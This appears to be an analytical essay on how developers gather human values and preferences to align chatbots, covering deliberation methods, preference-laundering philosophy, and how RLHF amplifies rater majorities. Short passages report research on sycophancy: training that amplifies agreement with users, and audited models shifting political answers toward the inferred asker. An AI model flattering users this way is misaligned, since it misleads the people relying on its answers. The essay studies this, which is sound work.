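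Or the discussion may have reminded people of something they already cared about, such as keeping families together. Their answers would then reflect their values better, but this is hard to distinguish from the discussion changing which value they apply. A party cue changed which value Cohen's students applied, and a moving story from someone at the same table could do the same. So an answer that moves away from the party line isn't necessarily closer to what the person cares about most.

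Researchers could separate these explanations by sending some people only the briefing materials. If these people changed their answers as much as those who attended, information alone could explain the result. To test for conformity, researchers could give everyone the same briefings and experts but randomly vary how many Democrats and Republicans sit at each table. If people's final answers followed the majority at their own table, the others at the table would be influencing them. If participants returned to their old answers after a few months but still remembered the facts, information would be a less convincing explanation.

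### Letting an AI system mediate

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained an AI system to mediate written discussions in small groups in the United Kingdom. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a political or social question. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one with broad support. Members then criticized the statement, and the system revised it.

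In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together afterwards. The successful statements included points made by dissenters as well as the majority's position.

Because people wrote alone, they had less reason to worry about how others would react. But they read a well-written statement that claimed to express what the group had in common, which may have moved some of them towards it. The system also chose its statements by predicting which ones people would endorse. A person may endorse a statement because it expresses her value, because it is a compromise she can live with, or because the wording hides what she would object to. As with values cards, researchers could check by asking each member to apply the statement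 to a particular case, such as the frightened girl's question about abortion.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, talking to a partisan chatbot changed how people felt about the parties but not their positions on the issue. Compared with people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them, people favored their own party over the other about 11% less when the opposing party's chatbot agreed with them, and about 7% less when their own party's chatbot disagreed. Nearly all the effects had disappeared a month or more later.

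If those positions had depended on party loyalty, we might expect them to have shifted a little when people felt less warmly towards their party. They may not have shifted because the change in feeling was small, or because participants had picked issues that mattered to them, where party cues tend to be weaker. Participants were also less satisfied with the conversations that challenged their expectations, although the quality of the discussion was as good or better. Organizers who judge a discussion by how much people enjoyed it might therefore drop the conversations most likely to weaken party loyalties.

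### Which parts of a preference remain?

These methods affect different parts of a preference, and each leaves some partisan answers in place.

| Method | What it can weaken | What it can leave in or add |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Loyalty that divides the opinion groups | Loyalty that the groups share, and vague statements |
| OpenAI's ranking exercise | Views that only some participants hold | Agreement on a reply for opposite reasons |
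| Deliberative Polling | Reliance on a party for lack of information | Pressure from the room |
| AI mediation | Wording that only one side would accept | Compromises that hide a disagreement |

None of these counting rules separates means from ends. Blair and colleagues looked at a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, in which 339 people voted on 54 comments. Under Polis's rule, the top comment was a prediction that customers would have to pay more and might go out less. One of the researchers' two measures favored a comment that businesses shouldn't be able to pay less than a livable wage, and the other favored a comment that the policy was a good but imperfect start on reducing income inequality. The rules treat this forecast, moral principle and policy judgment the same way, even though someone can agree that prices will rise and still want the higher wage.

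Discussion gives people more of a chance to explain such differences. If the father who wants his email automated told his group about his children, someone might suggest shorter working hours instead. But unless the organizers recorded his reason, the final survey would show only whether he still supported automation.

Researchers could measure how well bridging resists party loyalty. They could randomly assign participants to two runs of the same Polis conversation and tell only one group which statements each party supports. If bridging filters out partisan answers, roughly the same statements should rank highest in both runs. Some of the statements should express positions that both parties support, because bridging is least able to filter out partisan answers to those.

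## Can a political conviction itself be a value?

Bridging drops a statement when one side rejects it, and Moral Graph Elicitation is designed to replace a slogan with something more personal. Both treat political positions as obstacles to finding out what people care about. This approach suits a party supporter who has hardly thought about chatbots better than it suits a nurse who spent ten years caring for patients without insurance and concluded that the state should pay for health care. If an interviewer asked what she cares about most, she might name that conviction first.

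### The argument for filtering

The case for filtering out political positions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system should answer to what people care about.
2. Some of the positions people state don't express what they care about.
3. An interviewer can find out which positions these are and what, if anything, lies beneath them.
4. So developers should trace these positions to what lies beneath them, and set them aside if nothing does.

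People care about what is right as well as what they would enjoy, so a system guided by what they care about must be guided by some of their moral and political convictions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. That answer is enough if she only wants to know what users would enjoy. If she wants to know what is right all things considered, the copyright owners may deserve a veto.

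The second premise has the best evidence. Party cues change people's answers, and many partisan claims about facts disappear when people are offered small payments for accuracy. The third premise is much weaker. The students Cohen studied sincerely gave respectable reasons for positions their party had influenced, and the chatbot in the 2023 trial found a value for almost everyone, whether or not that value explained their first answer.

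Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only positions that don't express what someone cares about. Moral Graph Elicitation applies to more positions than that, because Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it defends a social order, whatever led the speaker to it. The nurse's conviction fits that definition, but the evidence about party cues is no reason to look for an underlying value.

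The argument also assumes that a borrowed position should not count. In an election it counts as much as any other, since nobody checks voters' reasons. A developer could reply that elections decide who governs, while she is only collecting information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar view, treating the preferences people report as information about what they care about. That reply is good as long as she is asking for advice. If she announces the result as the public's decision, people whose answers she set aside can fairly complain that they had no vote.

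### Claims about what people owe to others

Someone who says "abortion is murder" is claiming that the fetus is someone whom other people may not kill, not describing herself. An interviewer who then asks what she pays attention to in her own choices changes the subject from what people owe the fetus to how she lives. In the published abortion interview, the claim did not appear on the card at all.

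Klingefjord and colleagues use criteria from trial participants to show how positions on both sides would look as values. On the left, they replace "Pro-choice" with criteria such as whether ChatGPT can encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. On the right, they replace "Follow the word of the religious leader" with whether ChatGPT can help her find people with more wisdom and life experience.

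The left-hand position loses much less in this change, because it is largely a view about how to treat a pregnant woman and still makes sense as advice about how to treat her. Many people on the other side hold a view about the fetus, which the new criteria don't mention. A chatbot could follow those criteria perfectly by suggesting that the girl talk to her grandmother and then helping her find a clinic.

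The same thing would happen to convictions that almost everyone now shares. "Slavery should be abolished" defends one social order over another, so it is ideological in the 2024 paper's sense. An interviewer might have asked an abolitionist what he attended to when dealing with other people, and written a card about noticing their suffering and respecting their dignity. A slaveholder who thought of himself as kind could have approved that card, even though the abolitionist's point was that nobody may own another person, no matter how well they treat them.

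Edelman and colleagues use the rejection of slavery as an example of moral progress that a preference ranking can't distinguish from an arbitrary change. They also complain that preferences make moral disagreements look like differences in taste. A collection of cards describing what each person attends to can have the same effect.

Defenders of the method can reply that participants were asked how a chatbot should advise a frightened girl, not what the law should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should train an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which differ from anyone's overall preferences about the world. Two doctors who vote for opposite abortion laws might agree that a colleague should let a patient finish speaking, tell her the truth and not frighten her, and much of the guidance a chatbot needs is of this kind.

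But the disputed question still arises for an adviser. On the same account, a good assistant respects other people's interests and might refuse to help a user harm them. The two sides disagree about whether an abortion harms *someone*. If a parent asked about abandoning a newborn, nobody would accept an assistant that only explored the parent's feelings. The woman in the interview thinks the two cases are alike. She may be wrong, but pointing out that a chatbot only gives advice doesn't show that she is.

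The reply would also fail if developers used the cards for something other than chatbot advice. Edelman and colleagues suggest that moral graphs could guide AI agents that act as democratic representatives, for example by negotiating limits on building projects that affect millions of people. People's convictions would matter most there, because those agents would help decide what the rules should be. But an interviewer would already have removed some of those convictions on the grounds that a chatbot only gives advice.

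Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method cannot resolve questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses. They expect such questions to appear as cycles in the graph, and suggest using separate personalized models or a vote to handle them. But a conflict can produce a cycle only if the cards record it. The trial's graph had only one small cycle, perhaps because people mostly agreed or because the interviews had already removed what they disagreed about.

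Developers could instead record such claims as proposed norms. Edelman and colleagues distinguish values from norms, which are shared rules such as keeping promises, and want AI systems to represent both. An interviewer could write down "Nobody may kill a fetus" in those words, along with the speaker's reason, and other participants could say whether they accept the reason. They would still disagree about abortion, but their disagreement would be about the claim the speaker made.

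### Loyalty, tradition and solidarity

Many people also value loyalty for its own sake. A Catholic may follow her church's teaching on a question she hasn't studied because trusting the church is part of how she wants to live. A union member may refuse to cross a picket line whatever he thinks of the strike. An interviewer who looks for a more personal value behind these answers assumes that people are most themselves when they decide alone.

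Klingefjord and colleagues partly answer this objection. Unlike peer pressure, the wish for a "shared cause with others" counts as a value for them, though one that has little to do with what the ideology claims to be about. So the method can allow for solidarity. An interviewer could write a card about standing by people who have stood by you, which might help a chatbot advise someone torn between a friend and a promotion.

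This separates valuing a group from valuing each of its positions. The party supporter could have a sincere card about loyalty and still have no opinion of his own about abortion advice. A developer also has a practical reason not to count his answer in full, even if his loyalty is admirable. If a million people repeat what one politician told them, counting every answer in full gives that politician a million votes, and the developer learns little that she couldn't have learned by asking the politician.

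Separating values from peer pressure is harder. Most people learned to be honest from adults who pressed them to tell the truth, and they value honesty anyway. Goren's evidence that party shapes people's basic principles is about where those principles come from. Even so, people may care deeply about principles they took from a party.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several kinds of social influence. Someone may follow a norm only because it is convenient. Influence can also be constitutive, meaning that it is part of what the person cares about, as with a parent's concern for a child's well-being or a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. Or it can be oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests.

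The feminist's conviction is political, and she may have learned it from a movement, but it is still one of her values. To distinguish it from a preference produced by oppression, someone has to judge the influence as well as the person, and people's politics affect how they judge. For example, observers can disagree about whether a devout wife has found her vocation or her church taught her to want very little.

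### Which preferences have philosophers wanted to leave out?

Preference utilitarians hold that society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. They were debating whether every preference should count long before anyone surveyed the public about chatbots.

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi proposed replacing the "manifest" preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He would also exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survived this correction. He argued that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

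Neither rule excludes ordinary party loyalty. The party supporter could have his facts right, reason carefully and still want to side with his party. Harsanyi's second rule would exclude his preference only if he wanted chatbots to refuse because of his own spite towards the other party.

Harsanyi also separated personal preferences from moral ones, which give everyone's interests equal weight. To judge a society morally, he argued, a person should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in it. She would then choose the society with the highest average utility, where U stands for how well each of the n people's personal preferences are satisfied:

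W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Suppose private health insurance gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 0, and public insurance gives each of them 7. Public insurance is better because its average utility is 7, compared with 6 for private insurance. The nurse's conviction is her judgment about which system has the higher average. If a developer added that conviction to the calculation as one more preference, the patients' interests would be counted twice, once directly and once through her. On Harsanyi's view, her conviction isn't a preference to satisfy, but it may well be right, and a developer should want to hear her argument.

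The formula doesn't specify who belongs among the n people, and many opponents of abortion would include the fetus while many supporters would not. Correcting everyone's preferences for errors of fact and logic may not reduce this disagreement.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, also writing in 1977, objected to counting what he called external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should have or do. Suppose 30 people in a hundred would like a chatbot to help plan their same-sex weddings. The other 70 would never ask for this help, but think chatbots should refuse to give it. Refusal wins 70 to 30 if every preference counts, but has no support if only people's preferences about their own lives count.

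Excluding external preferences protects a minority from other people's disapproval, but it would also exclude kindness. The crisis-line volunteer's wish about how a chatbot should treat the frightened girl is external too, because it concerns someone else. Most answers to the trial's abortion scenario were also external, since few participants could have been Christian girls considering an abortion. If a developer asks people how a chatbot should treat others, applying Dworkin's distinction strictly would mean discarding nearly all their answers.

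Dworkin himself would have left these preferences in the count and used rights to block the decisions they were likely to produce. Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986) calls this an output filter, because it rules out certain results whatever people want. An input filter ignores certain preferences from the start. Goodin preferred input filters for cruel and degrading preferences. He argued that a state disrespects someone when it counts a wish to humiliate them, even if a right later protects them.

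That argument doesn't apply to most political convictions, because they humiliate nobody. A developer could record the woman's belief that abortion is murder in her own words, and protect a girl who asks about abortion with a separate rule that the chatbot must not deceive or threaten her.

Goodin also looked in people's own preferences for reasons to ignore some of them. One is a truce in which each person gives up meddlesome preferences if everyone else does too. This is a promising basis for discounting party-line answers, since a Democrat and a Republican might both agree that neither party's talking points should shape a chatbot they share. But the woman who thinks abortion is murder would probably refuse, because she would be giving up someone else's protection and not just a wish of her own.

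Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, goes much further. He asks which moral norms people would endorse if they had no existing moral commitments, and argues that they would choose norms that help to satisfy all their nonmoral goals. This avoids defending one moral rule by appealing to another that the speaker already accepts. It is a way to justify norms, but it would be a strange way to find out what people value, because it sets aside the nurse's conviction along with the party supporter's if each holds it as a moral commitment.

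The economist Amartya Sen gave the best reason for counting convictions as values. In another work from 1977, he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her miserable acts from sympathy, and her own life improves if she succeeds. Someone who feels no worse off but is ready to act because she thinks torture is wrong acts from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they know will make their own lives worse. Sen added that many commitments are to a particular group, such as a family, a local community or a social class, rather than to everyone.

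A political conviction can be a commitment of this kind. The nurse might pay higher taxes for public insurance that she never needs. She cares about the policy because she thinks her patients are entitled to it, and she acts on that conviction when she votes and perhaps when she chooses where to work. Her conviction is therefore a value, even if she also expects public insurance to make people healthier.

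### Does a format for values avoid borrowed standards?

Edelman and colleagues object that economists who "launder" preferences use standards that come from outside those preferences, because a ranking of preferences can't show which choices to exclude. Harsanyi's definition has the same problem, since someone must decide which facts are relevant and which state of mind is best for choosing.

Goodin tried to avoid this problem by using people's preferences about their own preferences. If a smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, a policy-maker who ignores his craving is following the smoker's own standard. Likewise, a participant could tell a developer to ignore any answer she gave only because of her party. But Goodin concedes in a footnote that if preferences differ only in strength, nothing favours the smoker's weak wish over his strong craving. To side with the wish, Goodin has to appeal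 to something else, such as the smoker's self-respect. He also admits that these internal reasons may not remove every preference people would want to exclude.

Edelman and colleagues present their approach as a kind of grammar. They want rules for what can count as a value that leave people free to choose which values to hold, just as a grammar determines what counts as a sentence but not what people say. One such rule, that a value can't be merely instrumental, would exclude "acquiring wealth".

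The abortion example shows that a format can still favour one side. A list of things to pay attention to can include "whether she feels free to decide" and, if the interviewer asks, "anyone affected who can't speak for themselves". But "never do this" doesn't naturally fit in such a list. Someone who believes in a prohibition doesn't want an adviser to weigh the victim's interests against everything else.

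Another of their suggestions comes from the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks values emerge as considerations that prove good from many people's standpoints, as honesty does. Devotion to one's own village or church would do worse by this standard, because outsiders have less reason to share it. The standard may be sensible as a view of ethics, but it favors people who prize universal principles over people who prize particular ties.

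So their approach borrows standards too. They argue that everyone must, and that a researcher should state her theory of value openly instead of pretending that preferences are neutral. That is fair, and a published rule is easier to challenge than a hidden one. But it also means they can't reject laundering just because it relies on outside standards, and have to show that their own standards are better.

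It also matters who applies the standards. In the same book, Goodin argues that public officials can sometimes judge people's interests better than the people themselves, because officials have no personal stake in the matter and voters can remove them. A chatbot company does have a stake, since it may lose customers over a controversial answer, and its users can't vote it out. It might therefore dismiss an inconvenient conviction as a slogan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to be able to justify a system's standards to each person concerned, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. At a minimum, an interviewer should tell participants before the interview what she will do with a political answer.

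### Three tests that don't judge the content

Developers could try to avoid judging which convictions are good by asking how a person holds them. For example, an interviewer could ask:

- Would you still want this if your side dropped it?
- Can you say what it protects?
- Do you still endorse it after thinking it over?

Suppose three people believe that a chatbot should not help a company replace striking workers. A retired bus driver was on strike for eleven weeks in her twenties and remembers which families ran out of money first. A student adopted the view last spring, when his friends did, and learned the arguments from a leaflet. An electrician won't cross a picket line because his father never did, and when people ask him why, he says you just don't.

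| Question | Bus driver | Student | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still want it if your side dropped it? | No | No | Yes |
| Can say what it protects? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Still endorse it after reflection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bus driver fails the first test even though her view comes from experience. She thinks a strike protects people only if nearly everyone supports it, so if the unions gave up the rule, her keeping to it alone would achieve nothing. The electrician would keep to it alone, but he can't explain it. He may value the tradition, or his father's example, in a way that an explanation would not improve.

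The student gives the same three answers as the bus driver, so the tests don't distinguish them. The interviewer could ask both why they would change their minds. The bus driver would describe coworkers whom the rule no longer protected, while the student might admit that only his friends' opinion had changed. But the student might have learned the bus driver's answer from the leaflet.

People may also answer the questions wrongly. Many of Cohen's students would probably have said that they would keep their view if Democrats dropped it, so randomly assigning party cues would test this better than asking them. The second question favours people who are good at explaining themselves, and Cohen's students could fill an editorial explaining positions they had borrowed from their party. Answers to the third depend on how long people reflect, what they read and whom they talk to. Someone who grew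 up with few choices may have learned to want little and may still endorse that after years of thought.

The tests aren't neutral either. They favor independence, clear expression and deliberation, which not everyone values equally. But they apply in the same way to the left and the right, and people can use them to examine their own answers.

A developer would also have to decide how many tests a conviction must pass. If she kept only convictions that passed all three, she would probably keep the nurse's and lose all those in the table. If she set aside only those that failed all three, she would keep the bus driver's and the electrician's, but also the student's. The second rule seems better. It gives the student's friends a little more influence than they deserve, but under the first rule the developer would conclude that a woman who went eleven weeks without pay doesn't care about strikes.

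## What does this change in training AI on human preferences?

Developers use people's answers to train chatbots, and training can turn a slight majority among the raters into something a chatbot does nearly every time. So the small extra influence that the student's friends have through his answer can matter in training, though it would hardly matter in an opinion poll.

### How training enlarges a small majority

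Suppose the developer hires 60 raters who support one party and 40 who support the other. They compare pairs of replies that are identical except that each contains a different party's slogan. Every rater picks their own side's slogan 82% of the time, which is how often the party supporter in the earlier example chose refusal. In the whole pool, the majority's slogan wins this often:

0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.564

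The reward model doesn't know which party a rater supports, so it learns a single score for each reply. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.564 / 0.436) = 0.26

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. She usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from its original behavior, since otherwise it might learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, the chatbot's chance of giving reply y is:

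π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the chance of that reply before training, r(y) is its score, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes all the chances add up to one. If the chatbot originally used each slogan half the time and λ is 0.1, the majority's slogan is about 13 times (exp(2.57)) as likely as the other one after training, so the chatbot uses it 93% of the time. Even the majority's own raters didn't choose it that often, and the other 40 raters would rarely see their slogan.

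| Majority's share of the raters | How often the pool picks its slogan | How often the chatbot uses it (λ = 0.2) | How often the chatbot uses it (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 51.3% | 56% | 63% |
| 60% | 56.4% | 78% | 93% |
| 70% | 62.8% | 93% | 99.5% |

With λ at 1, the chatbot would match the pool. The example also assumes that both sides are equally loyal, that the reward model learns the pool's odds exactly, and that the chatbot has only these two replies to choose from. The result also depends on how often the chatbot used the majority's slogan before training. If it had used it 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to only 12%.

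*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For a given difference in scores, a little training changes a behavior most when the chatbot already shows it about half the time. If a few sycophantic replies score extremely high, heavy training can make sycophancy more common even though accurate replies score higher on average.

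The paper also covers a simpler method, in which the chatbot writes several replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With four replies, each equally likely to contain either slogan, the user would see the majority's slogan 94% of the time, because the other slogan would appear only if all four replies contained it. A pool that picked the majority's slogan just 51% of the time would have the same effect as a more lopsided one, as long as the reward model learned to score that slogan higher.

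Developers often want training to strengthen a weak signal. If 56.4% of raters chose a reply that listened to the frightened girl, and most of the others were just careless, few people would object to a chatbot that listened to her 93% of the time. The formula works the same way in that case as it does for the slogan, so developers have to know what the raters were responding to.

### What do real comparisons contain?

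Real raters seem to reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing comparison data that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. The paper warns that a reward model can learn this kind of bias, which training then amplifies.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven widely used datasets for such signals without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of replies, they turned both into numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one set from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then broke each difference into a few features, typically four of a possible 32. A language model described the features in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's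 chance of winning, after allowing for its length.

On comparisons that excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, the features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting people's choices. So a developer can describe in plain language much of what a reward model would learn from subjective comparisons, and check it before training.

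Some results are reassuring about partisanship. For a dataset called PRISM, researchers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects with chatbots. A neutral tone that avoided partisan language raised the chance that people preferred a reply by 9 percentage points, while asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. Refusing to give any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14, so people didn't want the chatbot to avoid the subject either. But these are averages over everyone, so they don't show whether people disliked their own side's partisan language as much as the other side's.

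Preferences also differ between the datasets. Flippant jokes made people more likely to prefer a reply on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, but less likely to prefer it in a dataset that Anthropic collected. Developers often mix such datasets, and the proportions they use have the same effect as the 60–40 split in the example, even if nobody chose them with jokes in mind.

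In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people compared four replies that a model had written to reflect different values, replies that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The raters may still have cared about the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Someone who wants a cheap weekend away, for example, may care about the climate and still be annoyed by a paragraph about eco-lodges. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to give lower scores to any reply that emphasizes sustainability, including a reply to someone who wants to insulate a house.

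### When groups differ but the reason is unknown

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets record who the raters are, so researchers can compare groups. In Community Alignment, raters with different politics responded differently to sustainability, technology-based solutions, and cultural or spiritual reflections. Raters from different countries also differed over replies that favored traditional, cautious choices. Movva and colleagues list how unlikely each of these differences is to be due to chance, but not how large it is. Individual raters disagreed most about whether a reply should use paragraphs or bullet points.

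Knowing a rater's politics doesn't reveal why she marked a reply down. A conservative might reject a travel plan that recommends "sustainable" hotels because she associates the word with the other party, expects those hotels to cost more, or thinks a travel assistant should leave moral choices to her. The dataset would record the same choice in each case. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause people's choices, but add that a model can learn those features anyway.

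Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices in writing. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature the method had found in the pair of replies, compared with 33% for features picked at random, which is good evidence that the features are real. But an explanation such as "it gave practical tips" describes the reply, and a developer would still have to ask why the rater wanted practical tips.

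Political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 language models and asked more than 10,000 people in the United States whether the answers were slanted. According to Stanford's business school, where Hall works, people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning.

In a later round that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers without a slant much higher. This result may be partly circular, because participants also judged the slant, and people may not notice a slant they agree with. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same models. But Democrats also saw it in three of the five models that Hall compares by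 party, so they weren't simply approving of whatever favored their side.

If people prefer unslanted answers, the slogan example becomes less worrying, because its raters could choose only between two slogans. Suppose raters on both sides would choose a reply with no slogan over their own side's slogan 60% of the time, and over the other side's slogan 87% of the time. The plain reply would then beat the majority's slogan in 71% of the pool's comparisons, and training with λ at 0.1 would make both slogans very rare. This change would come from adding a third reply, with the raters as loyal to their sides as before. Movva and colleagues make a related point, that a dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if its replies differ in that feature.

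Hall's results show that supporters of different parties rate answers differently, but not whether this comes from values or party loyalty. Testing that requires varying the party cue, which DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did with 2,144 Americans in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians.

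People who saw no message moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who saw the warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less, and also wrote and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between the warning's effect on Republicans and its effect on Democrats.

So a party cue can change how people respond to the same chatbot. It may matter less in ordinary comparison data, where both replies come from unnamed models and any distrust should apply to both. But a rater who recognizes the style of a company she associates with the other side might rate its replies lower. She could probably also give plenty of reasons, as Cohen's students did.

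A developer worried about slant will want to test the finished chatbot, but the result also depends on what the prompt reveals about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models. All six leaned left on all three sets of questions, but their answers shifted considerably when the prompt identified the person asking as a conservative Republican. People similarly give different answers to different survey interviewers. A single score can't describe a chatbot's politics, because one that leans left with an anonymous tester may lean right with a user who has mentioned voting Republican.

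### What do researchers mean by "values"?

Many alignment papers don't separate preferences from values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% based values on principles. Only about one paper in ten named a specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

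These figures probably overstate the problem in the field as a whole. Smart and colleagues started with four well-known papers and collected later work, up to 2024, that cited them. All four are about training systems on human feedback, which helps explain why the papers citing them rely on preferences. A search that started with work by philosophers such as Gabriel would have found more definitions.

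The two people who read each paper also disagreed at times. They gave the same answer about whether a paper defined values 75% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most papers got the same answer. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22 for this question. It was 0.47 for whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, so the 82% figure is more reliable than the 79% figure. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, and a version that adjusts for this gives 0.50 for the first question and 0.71 for the second.

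Readers agreed less often on other questions. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account of values was "thin" or "thick", so the paper's finding that 66% of papers describe values thinly deserves little weight. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. The paper reports average agreement of around 85%, but the figures it lists for 15 questions average about 70%.

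Developers can train AI on preferences without confusing them with values. One of the four original papers, from OpenAI, accurately described its model as being aligned with the preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's own labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general. Developers confuse the two when they train a chatbot on such preferences and then describe it as sharing humanity's values.

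### Keep the preferences, but model where they come from

Developers have good reasons to keep using comparisons, which are cheap, cover a very wide range of requests, and let people judge two replies even if they can't explain their standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize the approach at length, accept that it works for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, buying groceries or solving math homework. People usually know how they would trade price against quality in a supermarket, so a single score can represent what they want there, but the same score is unlikely to work for decisions that involve other trade-offs.

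A developer could also try to remove party loyalty from the data. In the slogan example, the reward model could learn one number for the reply and another for the effect of a rater's own party supporting it, and the developer would train the chatbot on only the first. Because the replies are otherwise identical, the gap would shrink to zero and the chatbot would go on using each slogan half the time.

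To estimate the effect of loyalty, she would need to randomize whether raters see a party cue in some comparisons. These wouldn't have to be a large part of the dataset. If she had a thousand comparisons with the cue and a thousand without it, her estimate of an effect as large as the party supporter's 2 points would typically be off by only about 0.1. But the result would apply only to the topics she tested.

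Movva and colleagues show that developers can correct one part of a dataset and keep the rest. LMArena's voters strongly disliked refusals and often chose harmful replies over them. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 clearest cases and trained a reward model on the corrected data. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its scores on other tests stayed about the same.

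Few people will object to that correction, but it didn't follow from the data. The researchers decided that these preferences shouldn't count, much as Harsanyi decided that malice shouldn't. A developer could use the same technique to reverse every comparison in which a rater favored the nurse's view of health care. Developers should therefore publish which comparisons they reversed and why, so that raters and users can object.

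Movva and colleagues also adjusted predictions to individual raters, but only for harmless differences, such as whether a person liked paragraphs or lists. They learned this from up to 16 of the person's conversations, which slightly improved the predictions. A chatbot built this way could give people the format they like without also repeating their party's slogans.

Another proposal is to train AI on what people would want if they knew more, which would correct mistakes about how to achieve their goals. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to information. Someone may take up an art to learn to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life. Her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so a chatbot can't use this standard to choose between them.

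### Train the assistant for its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have developers train an AI system to meet standards for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. In the slogan example, one standard might be that an assistant doesn't volunteer party slogans. Supporters of both parties could accept that, since each side would otherwise risk hearing the other's slogans. This would spare the developer from having to find out whether her raters acted from loyalty or conviction, which is hard to do.

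Developers could ask raters which reply a good assistant should give to anyone who sent the message, instead of which reply they prefer. Developers already ask similar questions in many rating tasks, such as how well a reply follows the user's instructions. A rater who is loyal to a political party may still think that a good assistant would repeat the party's line, so developers should also show her the same kind of reply with the parties reversed.

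Priorities also differ by role, and a pooled ranking can hide this. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital where nurses may emphasize caring for the whole patient and speaking up for her, while physicians concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. If a developer combined their ratings, the larger profession would have more influence on every reply. With separate standards for each role, a system that helps nurses plan a patient's discharge could ask whether anyone at home can help with the stairs, while one that reads scans wouldn't need to.

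The difficulty is deciding who sets the standards. Li warns that a process open to everyone may favor communities that already have the organizations and free time to take part. A company could write the standards itself and call them the norms of the role. Agreeing on the role also wouldn't settle the dispute over advice about abortion.

### Give the system a thicker account of values

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value," which would record the structure of people's values and the reasons behind them. They criticize short written principles as well as rankings. In one of their examples, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction only to be helpful doesn't specify whether the chatbot should provide the answers, refuse so that the student learns the material, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. A thick model would include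 how helping someone relates to learning and to honesty, so a developer could see why the chatbot chose one reply and correct the model if it was wrong.

A thick model could also have prevented the mistake about sustainability. A developer who had recorded when people pay attention to sustainability, and what they hope to protect, wouldn't read a complaint about an irrelevant paragraph as indifference to the environment.

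But Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. The Meaning Alignment Institute has trained a small model on values in the format of the cards, but has not shown that users prefer its replies. Edelman and colleagues also leave questions open, including whether language models can apply a value reliably in different contexts.

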